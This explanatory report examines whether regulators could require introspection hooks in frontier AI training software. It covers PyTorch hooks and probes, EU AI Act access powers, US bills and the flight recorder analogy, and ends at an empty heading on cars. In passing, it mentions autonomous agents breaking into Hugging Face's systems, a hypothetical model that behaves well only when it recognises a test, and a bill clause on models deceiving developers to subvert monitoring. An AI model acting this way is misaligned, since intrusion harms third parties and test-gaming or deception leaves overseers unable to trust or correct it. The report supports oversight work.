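# Could Regulators Require Built-In Introspection Hooks in Frontier AI Training Frameworks?

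## What is an introspection hook, and what would a rule requiring one say?

An introspection hook is code that copies out a neural network's internal values while the network runs. Programmers have long used "hook" to mean a point where one program lets another run its own code, and engineers who build AI models use hooks for routine work such as finding bugs. The term does not refer to a model describing its own reasoning in words.

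A hook requirement is a legal rule that such code be present, working and open to an inspector. It would apply to the software that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. No known law requires hooks in training code. The closest is the European Union's power, held since August 2026, to demand access to a model's internal state.

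Interest in such rules comes partly from how little outsiders can currently see. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven pre-agreed questions and could not even query the main model involved. Reading a model's internal values requires much more access than querying it.

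### One step of training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, and training is the process that sets them. The training framework is the software that defines the model and runs its training across many chips. It repeats one short cycle over and over, which PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), a guide for users of the most widely used framework, sets out step by step. For a single layer of a language model it goes roughly like this:

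1. In the forward pass the model takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Each layer receives a list of numbers *a* from the layer before, multiplies it by its own table of weights *W*, and hands on the result, *z* = *Wa*. The numbers *a* and *z* are activations.
2. The program compares the prediction with the text that actually followed and reduces the error to a single number, the loss.
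3. In the backward pass the framework works back from the loss through every layer and calculates how much the loss would change if each number changed slightly. These rates of change are gradients. If *g* is the gradient for the layer's output *z*, the gradient for its weights is *g aᵀ*, that is, every entry of *g* times every entry of *a*.
4. A component called the optimizer moves each weight a small step against its gradient. In the simplest case *W* becomes *W* − *η g aᵀ*, where *η* sets the size of the step.

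Because of the formula in the backward pass, two readings at one layer, *a* on the way forward and *g* on the way back, are enough to calculate the exact gradient that a piece of training text produced there. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, used this fact to build a library that traces a model's outputs to the training examples behind them. For a text of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) and a layer with *Nᵢ* inputs and *Nₒ* outputs, the two readings contain *T*(*Nᵢ* + *Nₒ*) numbers, while the full gradient contains *NᵢNₒ*. With a 512-token text and a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, that means storing about 8 million numbers instead of 64 million. The library's hooks collect these readings from existing training programs without edits to the training loop.

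Without a hook, the chips overwrite most activations and gradients almost immediately to reuse the memory. Developers usually watch a few summary curves, mainly the loss and the overall size of the gradients, which can be a coarse way to supervise training. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a software bug that took 4,000 iterations, more than six hours, to shift the loss by 3%. The paper's tool copies the values entering and leaving chosen parts of the model during a single iteration and compares them with those from a trusted version running on one chip. In Megatron-LM, a framework for training across many chips, the tool detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones, and adding it took fewer than ten lines of code.

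### What a hook does

In PyTorch a hook is a small function that the user gives to the framework, to run whenever a particular module (a layer, or a block of layers) has done its work. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```
saved = []

function copy_out(module, input, output):
    saved.append(copy of output)

handle = model.layer[20].register_forward_hook(copy_out)

for each batch of text:
    prediction = model(batch)        # forward pass; copy_out runs here
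    loss = error(prediction, batch)
    clear old gradients
    loss.backward()                  # backward pass; gradients appear
    optimizer.step()                 # weights change

handle.remove()                      # no more copying
```

The hook doesn't change the loop itself. One added line makes PyTorch run `copy_out` each time layer 20 produces an output, and a related command, `register_full_backward_hook`, does the same for gradients.

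Users can attach hooks to modules that somebody else wrote, so in principle an inspector could supply the hook and the developer the model. A hook can also return a changed value, which the network then uses for the rest of its calculation. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a plug-in for models already in service, calls reading values "passive" use and altering them "active" use. An inspector needs only passive hooks, and a developer would have good reason to refuse active ones. The last line of the example removes the hook. PyTorch's reference page for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the version that covers every module at once, describes it as "only intended for debugging/profiling purposes". Its designers made it for the convenience of the machine's owner, and nothing in it prevents the owner from removing it.

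An ordinary hook also misses some internal values. PyTorch's `register_forward_hook` typically exposes only a module's inputs and outputs, as Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. They offer a dummy module, HookPoint, which a developer can place almost anywhere in a model with two lines of code. Even HookPoint cannot read the attention scores, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier word. Fast systems compute these scores inside a fused kernel, a chip program that combines several steps for speed and never stores the values in between. Read literally, a rule that demanded "all internal values" would force developers to rewrite some of their fastest code.

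A hook can output summary statistics instead of raw numbers. The chip maker NVIDIA distributes a debugging tool for training that reads a short settings file listing layers and statistics, then logs those statistics for each layer. In the sample log in NVIDIA's *Getting started*, the activations at one layer in iteration 2 have a maximum of 4.3188, a mean of 0.0000 and a standard deviation of 0.9998. Even summaries are harder to collect for a large model, because developers split its numbers among many chips. According to NVIDIA's *Distributed training*, the user must tell the tool which group of chips to combine statistics across when it logs activations and gradients; otherwise each chip records statistics only for its own share.

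Such figures help an engineer who suspects a numerical fault, but they would be of little use to a safety inspector. The usual tool for safety inspection is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property, such as deception, from activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes trained to classify a whole text using activations from one layer in the middle of the model, with one list of numbers per token. Such probes began as a research method and now monitor for misuse in commercial products. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), they are attractive because they need little extra computation, since they reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

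### Hooks in training and hooks in use

Those monitors work at inference, when a finished model answers users. Hooks are easier to use there because the weights are fixed and, with no loss or backward pass, there are no gradients to collect. An inspector can feed in the same text a month later and get more or less the same activations. In training, the weights change at every step, so to reconstruct the activations of step 10,000, an inspector would need the weights from that step and the data that went in.

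Training frameworks also use memory-saving techniques that interfere with hooks. A common one discards activations during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass, so a hook fires twice on the same text. The hooks in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) have to skip the second firing to avoid double-counting. The evidence from Yu and colleagues and Ko and colleagues comes from inference, so it does not necessarily apply to training. The distinction between inference and training is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers as part of its training and the developer rewards the good ones.

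### Who controls the software

A training run uses several layers of software, usually with different owners. The top layer is the model code, which defines the network's structure. The developer writes this code, and frontier developers generally keep theirs private.

The framework sits below it. PyTorch is central to the industry, but individual maintainers hold technical authority over it, and companies cannot buy a seat. The maintainers must approve any addition to the core, though the BSD licence lets anyone alter a private copy. The PyTorch Foundation (2026), which has 33 member organisations, hosts both PyTorch and DeepSpeed, another tool for large-scale training. The main alternative is JAX, which originated at Google. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* names JAX and a companion system, ML Pathways, as the training software for that model. *Building production AI on Google Cloud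 TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025) lists Anthropic, xAI and Apple among the companies that use JAX as one of their tools.

Compilers and kernels then turn the framework's instructions into programs for a particular chip. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* describes a set of loosely coupled parts, including a separate library for custom kernels. A developer with enough engineers can write its own kernels. Drivers and other chip software sit below this layer. On NVIDIA's chips the key part is CUDA, which a news report carried by LexisNexis describes as proprietary and a standard among most developers. Finally, a cluster scheduler decides which job runs on which machines. Developers of large models use one called Slurm. NVIDIA bought the company behind it in December 2025 and has promised to keep the code open and vendor-neutral.

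The numbers carry less meaning at lower levels of this stack. In the model code, an engineer can point to the output of layer 20. A driver handles blocks of memory and chip programs without such labels, and a scheduler records which job used which chips and for how long, but no activations.

### What the rule could require, and of whom

"Requiring hooks" can mean at least four duties, and much confusion comes from running them together.

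1. Inspectability. The developer must keep the model in such a state that an inspector can attach hooks and read its internal values on request.
2. Continuous recording. Hooks must run throughout training, whether or not anyone has asked a question.
3. Retention. The developer must keep the records, or some summary of them, for a set period.
4. Reporting. The developer must send records to an authority, either on a schedule or after some triggering event.

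Inspectability is close to what auditors call white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights, activations and gradients and the ability to train it further. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. The paper also describes an intermediate form, "de facto" white-box access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. Developers would probably find this version easiest to accept. A rule would also have to specify how deep the access goes. Goyal and colleagues treat depth as a scale that starts with the model's output, moves to the scores behind that output, and then goes back one layer at a time towards the input.

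A developer could meet one of these duties without meeting the others. It could offer full inspectability and record nothing, or run probes continuously as a live alarm and delete the activations a second later. Existing proposals do not fully match a duty of continuous recording either. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals and training processes, and they recommend periodic assessments, reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring. But their examples of what to monitor continuously are the behaviour of the public interface and changes in configuration, which an auditor can follow without hooks in the training code. What a reporting duty covers depends on its trigger. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and legislators defined that term so narrowly that, as Goyal and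 colleagues note, the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

Regulators would also have to decide who must comply. Applying the rule to framework maintainers would achieve the least, though it seems the most direct way to get hooks into training frameworks. PyTorch already has hooks, and its maintainers can't control whether a company turns them on, removes them from its own copy, or trains on a private framework. Model developers are a more natural target because they write the model code and decide what runs. Cloud and chip companies control the machines but are badly placed to interpret activations. They might still be able to confirm which code a developer ran, for instance through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware.

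Whoever must comply, the regulator can write the duty as a design standard or a performance standard. A design standard prescribes how to build the product. It might require every layer to carry a forward hook that logs its output once per thousand steps. A performance standard prescribes a result and leaves the method open. It might require that an inspector be able to obtain the activations of any layer, for any input, within two days.

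Any rule, whatever its duty, addressee and standard, must pass five tests. First, the hooks must be able to run inside a real frontier training system without unacceptable slowdown or storage use, which is much harder for continuous recording than for inspection on request. Second, the signals must tell an inspector something about a model's dangers that easier-to-obtain evidence would have missed. Third, the hooks must resist tampering, which is difficult to ensure when the company under inspection owns the code and can remove a hook with one command. Fourth, the rule must be lawful, which includes withstanding objections about trade secrets, security and free speech. Fifth, it must be enforceable abroad, because a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another.

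## What can regulators already demand to see inside a frontier model?

From December 2027, Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems are those used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must build in the recording before any official asks for the records, and Article 19 requires it to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

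But an event log is much coarser than a hook's output. Article 12 covers events that help reveal a risk or a substantial change in the system, or that help the provider and the user monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. A company that sold a hiring tool based on a frontier model could probably comply by logging the time, the application, the model version and the score, without saving any activations.

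The duty does not apply yet because EU lawmakers postponed it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amendments in the text of the Act. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 12 is mainly useful as a drafting precedent for a hook requirement, because it prescribes a technical capability in one sentence and leaves the engineering to the provider.

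### The European Commission's right to open a model

Frontier models as such fall under a different chapter of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models and has no counterpart to Article 12. That chapter relies on the investigative powers of the European Commission, the EU's executive. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission has been able to enforce the chapter's rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

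The Commission would normally begin with Article 91, which lets it demand the technical documentation that the Act makes providers keep, plus any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Afterwards, it can use Article 93 to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

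Article 101 allows fines for deliberate or negligent breaches of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. Failure to give access for an evaluation is a separate ground for a fine, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

Article 92 describes that access only briefly, mentioning application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program query another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed terms of access in four paragraphs. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

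A Commission decision to request access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including a time limit. It may also set minimum technical requirements, such as for latency (how long each answer takes) and throughput (how many answers the system can handle in a given time). Reading internal values can slow a model down, and a developer subject to such requirements could not comply with an interface that returned activations for only one prompt an hour.

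Paragraph 2 lists what the Commission may ask for:

- access through APIs, and internal access;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model".

The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It may include every level of access that the provider grants its own employees, and the wording clearly allows more. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

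The regulation never uses the words "activations" or "gradients", so much depends on what "system state" means. In a running neural network, the term most obviously covers the activations and the stored intermediate results that a language model reuses for text it has already processed. A developer's lawyer might argue that the "system" is the software around the model and that its state is the conversation history and the tools in use, but this reading seems weak because the same list includes the weights. The difference may not matter much, since an inspector who has the weights, the source code and a machine to run them on can attach hooks to read activations without help and run a backward pass to obtain gradients. The power is therefore close to white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, although their definition also includes the ability to train the model further, which the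 list does not mention.

The word "modify" goes beyond reading and appears to cover active hooks, which an evaluator might use to suppress a particular internal signal and see how the model then behaves. The Commission does not need the developer's consent for this.

Under paragraph 3, the Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise, a developer that could see which prompts an inspector sent and which layers the inspector read would learn what the inspector suspected and could prepare for the next visit. A law that made hooks run at all times would complicate this, because the hooks would record the inspection too, and somebody would have to decide who could read that part of the record.

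Paragraph 4 requires the provider to give access, without undue delay and within the time limit, to all elements of the model needed for the evaluation. Article 14(4) covers information that a provider shares in real time or nearly so. The Commission defines the method and duration, and may first invite the provider to propose a different method. The provision regulates how a provider shares such information, which could conceivably include a live feed of probe scores. It would be a stretch to read it as a general duty to produce the information.

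The regulation fits a finished model much better than a training run. "Interaction with the model" describes someone sending prompts and receiving answers, which doesn't happen in ordinary training, though reinforcement learning comes closer. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act. If so, the Commission could examine some models that developers keep for internal use, but only as they stood on the day of the request, along with any earlier versions the developer happened to save.

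Martino Lena worries instead that access is necessary but not enough, because the AI Office still relies partly on the companies' own criteria for what counts as frontier safety or compliance, and no one compels the companies to disclose choices such as when to stop testing as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of those choices. Hungary has suggested going further on access by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Martino Lena's objection has some force for hooks, because an inspector who obtains activations still needs a standard to judge them against, and the companies currently know far more than the AI Office about what normal readings look like.

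### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers access to model internals, but companies choose whether to sign it. Independent experts drafted it at the European Commission's invitation to show how developers could meet their duties under the EU AI Act. In Appendix 3.4 of the safety and security chapter, signatories promise adequate access for the teams that evaluate their models. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients and logits, the raw scores from which a language model chooses its next token.

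Under Measure 10.1 of the same chapter, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, the evaluations they ran and the safety measures they took. They hold these ready for the AI Office and retain them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. People write all of these records, so a developer could comply fully without storing any of the model's activations.

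Providers can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but the duties behind it still bind them. Article 55 of the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A signatory can point to the Code as its way of complying, while a company that hasn't signed must show another adequate way. If reading internal values becomes a normal part of state-of-the-art evaluation, a developer that cannot do it will find Article 55 hard to satisfy, whether or not it has signed. The Commission's power under Article 92 also does not depend on the Code.

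Appendix 3.4 also makes it harder for a signatory to claim to the Commission that its software cannot export activations, because it would have to explain how its own evaluation teams had been getting the access it promised them. The wording does allow the signatory to reply that it had not judged such access appropriate for its evaluations.

### State laws in America

American law gives regulators much less access to a model's internals. The binding rules on frontier AI come from the states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws by the Washington think tank AEI, groups the rules under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

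California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the developer and the assessors agree between themselves what the assessors may examine. The law gives state officials no right to query the model or read its activations.

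New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar pattern but has a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois law. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. That law also requires large developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This duty could conflict with a hook requirement, because developers would also have to secure any channel that carries internal values out of a model.

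Massachusetts may go further. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the state Senate passed a provision on 24 July that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill does not include it. Negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July and were still in talks on 3 December. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass a final text by 5 January 2027.

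The three enacted laws produce published plans, model reports and incident notices. A regulator can compare a notice with a plan, but would need a further power to check either against the inside of the model.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has so far enacted nothing comparable for frontier models, but it has three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

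The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July 2026 and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, which over the previous three years had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private assessor. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the verifier would continually assess the developer's risk controls and have access to unredacted material. Breaches of the bill's transparency and reporting duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the same summary.

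The bill lists nine matters that a developer's safety framework must address, including risk thresholds, the security of the weights and the response to incidents. The list does not include recording internal values, but verifiers could still ask for hooks. To obtain a licence, a verifier must submit a plan setting out its technologies, metrics and methods, and the government must revoke the licence if it finds that new technology has made those methods obsolete. If probes on activations outperformed behavioural tests, verifiers would have a commercial reason to ask for them, though this does not settle how readily developers would have to agree.

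*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four branches of the bill's definition of a critical safety incident require no actual harm. One covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. But a developer can only report deception that it detects, and the definition doesn't require it to look for any, inside the model or elsewhere, so a company with poor monitoring might have less to report than one with good monitoring.

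Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, has not formally joined the new one. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

They rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency duties under strong government oversight. A discussion draft, which is a text for comment with no legal standing, followed on 2 December, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. The draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test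 models before any deployment, including internal deployment.

Two powers in the draft bill might support a rule on hooks. Models would have to meet government safety standards, which could in principle require readable internals. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Officials could argue that oversight of a training run isn't meaningful if nobody can see inside the model, though developers would no doubt reply that the phrase refers to people and procedures. Most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after enactment.

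Senator Adam Schiff introduced the third bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to another Targeted News Service release. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations. Schiff had praised the idea of truly independent monitors within AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Licensing puts a regulator in an unusually strong position because it can refuse approval until it has seen what it wants, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may agree to show it a lot.

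These bills will all expire unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one.

The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That should put outsiders in the companies within weeks. Hiring an auditor does not by itself determine how deeply the auditor may look, and a company that drafts the auditor's contract has some say in that.

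### Can a right of access compel a developer to build the access?

Of the powers now in force, only the EU's clearly covers a model's internal state. It lets the Commission demand access, whereas under a hook requirement the means of access would already be built in. How much this difference matters depends on what happens when the Commission asks for something a developer's software cannot deliver.

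Suppose in March 2027 the AI Office suspects a model of behaving well only when it recognises a test. The Commission cannot settle the question from the documents, so it adopts an access decision. It asks for the activations after layers 20, 40 and 60 on 10,000 prompts of about 500 tokens each, to be delivered within fifteen working days, so that its experts can train a probe. If each layer produces 8,000 numbers per token and each number takes two bytes, the data comes to about 240 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But the developer's serving software returns only text. Its engineers compiled it for speed and left no point where a hook could attach.

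Article 2(2) requires the provider to ensure access free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the phrase is not limited to obstacles the provider created on purpose. It would therefore be a poor defence for the provider to say that it cannot hand over what it does not have. Nor would it help to add that its own employees cannot read activations from this software, because employee-level access is only one example of what the Commission may request.

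In practice the developer can probably comply, because it has the weights and can load them into a slower, uncompiled version of the model in which ordinary hooks work. The values may differ slightly from those in the commercial service, and the experts would need to know this. If fifteen days is too short, the developer can submit a reasoned request for more time under Article 13(2) before the deadline expires. The Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. Sending unusable data would not help the developer, since Article 14(5) treats it as if it had never arrived.

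The Commission can very likely require a developer to build an export tool after the request, if the model still exists. The developer has a stronger case against requests that take more work. If the experts wanted every attention score as well as the layer outputs, the developer could argue that the layer outputs are enough and that months of rewriting would be disproportionate, because fused kernels never store those scores. Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and proportionality is one of the regulation's stated aims.

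Suppose the probe suggests that the model does recognise tests, and the Commission wants to know when in training this began. It asks for activations from the previous autumn's training run. If the developer saved the weights every few thousand steps and kept the data in order, its engineers can reconstruct some of those activations. If it saved only the final weights, the activations cannot be recovered. The Commission would struggle to justify a fine, because Article 101 requires intent or negligence, and failing to record a training run is negligent only if the developer had a duty to record it. The chapter on general-purpose models contains no such duty.

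The European Commission probably could not create a standing duty to install introspection hooks by amending its own implementing regulation. It adopted the relevant part of that regulation under Article 92(6) of the AI Act, which lets it set detailed arrangements for evaluations. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of its parent law but cannot add a substantially new obligation, and requiring every developer to install hooks before any evaluation has begun looks like one. Article 12 weakens the case further because it requires built-in recording for high-risk systems, and a court could reasonably infer that the legislators chose not to require it for general-purpose models.

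Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce systemic risk once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. These measures might well include continuous monitoring of a model's activations. The Commission can also accept a developer's commitments and make them binding. Either way, it could obtain working hooks for future use, but only from one company at a time and only after an evaluation had raised such a concern.

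Developers might prepare for requests without being told to. A company that faces short deadlines and a possible fine of 3% of turnover has good reason to keep a version of its model to which hooks attach easily. The Commission can add to the pressure by keeping a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the matter is urgent and there is prima facie evidence of an infringement. But the same threat of investigation may discourage continuous recording, because stored activations could become evidence against the company, while a developer that has recorded nothing can truthfully tell the Commission that it has nothing to hand over. Storing activations also costs money.

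## What do flight recorders and trading records show about compulsory logging?

American airlines have had to carry flight data recorders since 1958, even though the recordings may be used against them. The early machines recorded altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time on metal foil or wire, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*. Regulators had tried to require recorders in the 1940s but gave up, largely because airlines could not get or maintain reliable equipment. A requirement for introspection hooks could fail in the same way if it took effect before the software was ready.

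### What an airliner must record

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, now prescribes 91 parameters for flight recorders on large airliners. The list in eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the text of regulation 14 CFR 121.344, runs from time and pressure altitude to the status of a standby rudder valve. An older rule, FAA's *14 CFR 121.343*, lists only 11.

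The list grew partly because crashes exposed its gaps. In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed at Colorado Springs, killing 25 people. Its recorder stored five parameters, and investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could not at first establish the cause. In 1994 another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. Its recorder stored more parameters, but not the position of the rudder or the pilots' pedals. The NTSB took four and a half years to conclude that the rudder had most likely jammed and moved the wrong way. Meanwhile, the FAA proposed a longer list to make investigations more thorough and help the industry spot trends before an accident. Every 737 built after August 2000 must now record four parameters covering the forces on the controls and the state of the rudder system.

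AI regulators have no such history to draw on. No AI disaster has yet gone unexplained because the activations at a particular layer weren't recorded, so a list of what to record would be mostly guesswork if written today.

The aviation rule requires older aircraft to record less. Those built by October 1991 must record 18 to 22 parameters, depending on their equipment, while those built after August 2002 must record 88. Many parameters are required only "when an information source is installed", a phrase that, according to the rule, is not meant to require new equipment. Regulators could similarly require hooks for layer outputs wherever the software already produces them, and exempt values that a fused kernel never stores.

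The recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the latest 25 hours. After a serious accident, the airline must remove the recorder and preserve the data for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB or the FAA asks. Many newer airliners record 1,024 twelve-bit words per second, so 25 hours takes only about 138 megabytes, compared with about 240 gigabytes for the activations in the AI Office's hypothetical request.

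Manufacturers must also show that the memory unit can survive a crash. The standard tests subject it to a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and 30 days at the water pressure found 6,000 metres down. AI records face a different danger, because the people or software under investigation may have access to them.

### Why investigators can use the data

The airline must keep documents that explain how to convert each recorded value into engineering units. Without them, an investigator couldn't tell that a stored value of 2,117 means, for example, a rudder angle of four degrees.

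Investigators can also relate the readings to each other, because they know the physics of flight. After the Pittsburgh crash, the NTSB had no rudder reading, so it used the aircraft's recorded motion and computer simulations to work out how the rudder must have moved. Missing readings are easier to recover in neural networks, because their arithmetic is known completely and anyone with the weights and the exact input can recalculate an activation almost perfectly. But activations don't have engineering units. No document converts the 3,000th number at layer 20 into a quantity that an inspector cares about, although a good probe might do this for one property at a time.

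The third advantage is an investigator with its own powers. The NTSB can enter premises, take the recorder and compel testimony without an airline's invitation, and it decides what to publish. It does not regulate or fine airlines. It can also work quickly. *Investigators release information from flight data recorder in Miami plane crash* (Rose, 2026) reports that after a cargo plane crashed in Miami in September 2026, investigators released flight recorder data within three days, and that the data raised questions about the two pilots' actions.

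### The recordings that airlines lost

Cockpit voice recorders capture conversation, radio calls and other sounds such as alarms. They came into use in 1966 and held 30 minutes of audio. The FAA's 2008 rule, *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations*, lengthened some recordings, and the standard became two hours. The rule also made the recorders' power supply more reliable.

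Once the recorder's memory is full, new sound replaces the oldest. A severe crash cuts the power and preserves the recording, but after a near miss the aircraft lands safely and the recorder keeps running. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the event was, new sound had replaced the recording of the approach.

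The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes this case and the campaign that followed. In October 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders and listed 14 events from 2003 to 2018 with overwritten recordings. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. Europe has required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since January 2021. Congress acted in May 2024, and the FAA published its final rule in February 2026, more than seven years after the recommendation.

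Cost does not explain the delay, since a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and the FAA put the total for new aircraft at $6.6 million a year. Replacing the recorders on existing aircraft is much more expensive, at about $25,000 each, or $582 million for the whole fleet. The FAA's rule does not require these replacements, but Congress has separately ordered airlines to make them on most large airliners by May 2030. AI developers would probably also find it much more expensive to add hooks to an existing training system than to design a new one with them.

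Even a recorder with a longer loop will overwrite the recording unless someone stops it in time. In July 2026 the FAA advised airlines to cut power to the voice recorder immediately after a reportable event (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*). The alert followed the case of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, whose voice recording nobody saved after the plane lost a fuselage panel in January 2024.

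### Who may hear the recordings

Pilots objected to the 25-hour rule mainly over privacy, a concern raised in 37 of the 114 submissions. Some pilots feared that employers would misread casual remarks, and that crews would then censor themselves and stop sharing information that keeps a flight safe. Others feared discipline, lawsuits or prosecution over earlier flights unrelated to an accident.

The FAA replied that its own rules bar it from using the recordings to impose civil penalties or to act against a pilot's licence. But those rules bind only the FAA, which has no say over what an airline does with a recorder once it is returned. Federal law also generally bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, though the NTSB publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. Ordinary flight data have less protection, as the quick release in Miami shows.

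The industry also shares safety information voluntarily. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, the FAA issued an order in October 2026 protecting some of this information to encourage more reporting.

The EU lacks this separation for AI. The European Commission both examines models and fines their developers, so developers have a stronger reason than airlines to record as little as the law allows. To get fuller records, legislators could send them to a separate investigator or bar their use in setting fines. The drawback is that the Commission might then hold good evidence of a breach that it could not use.

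### Recorders in cars

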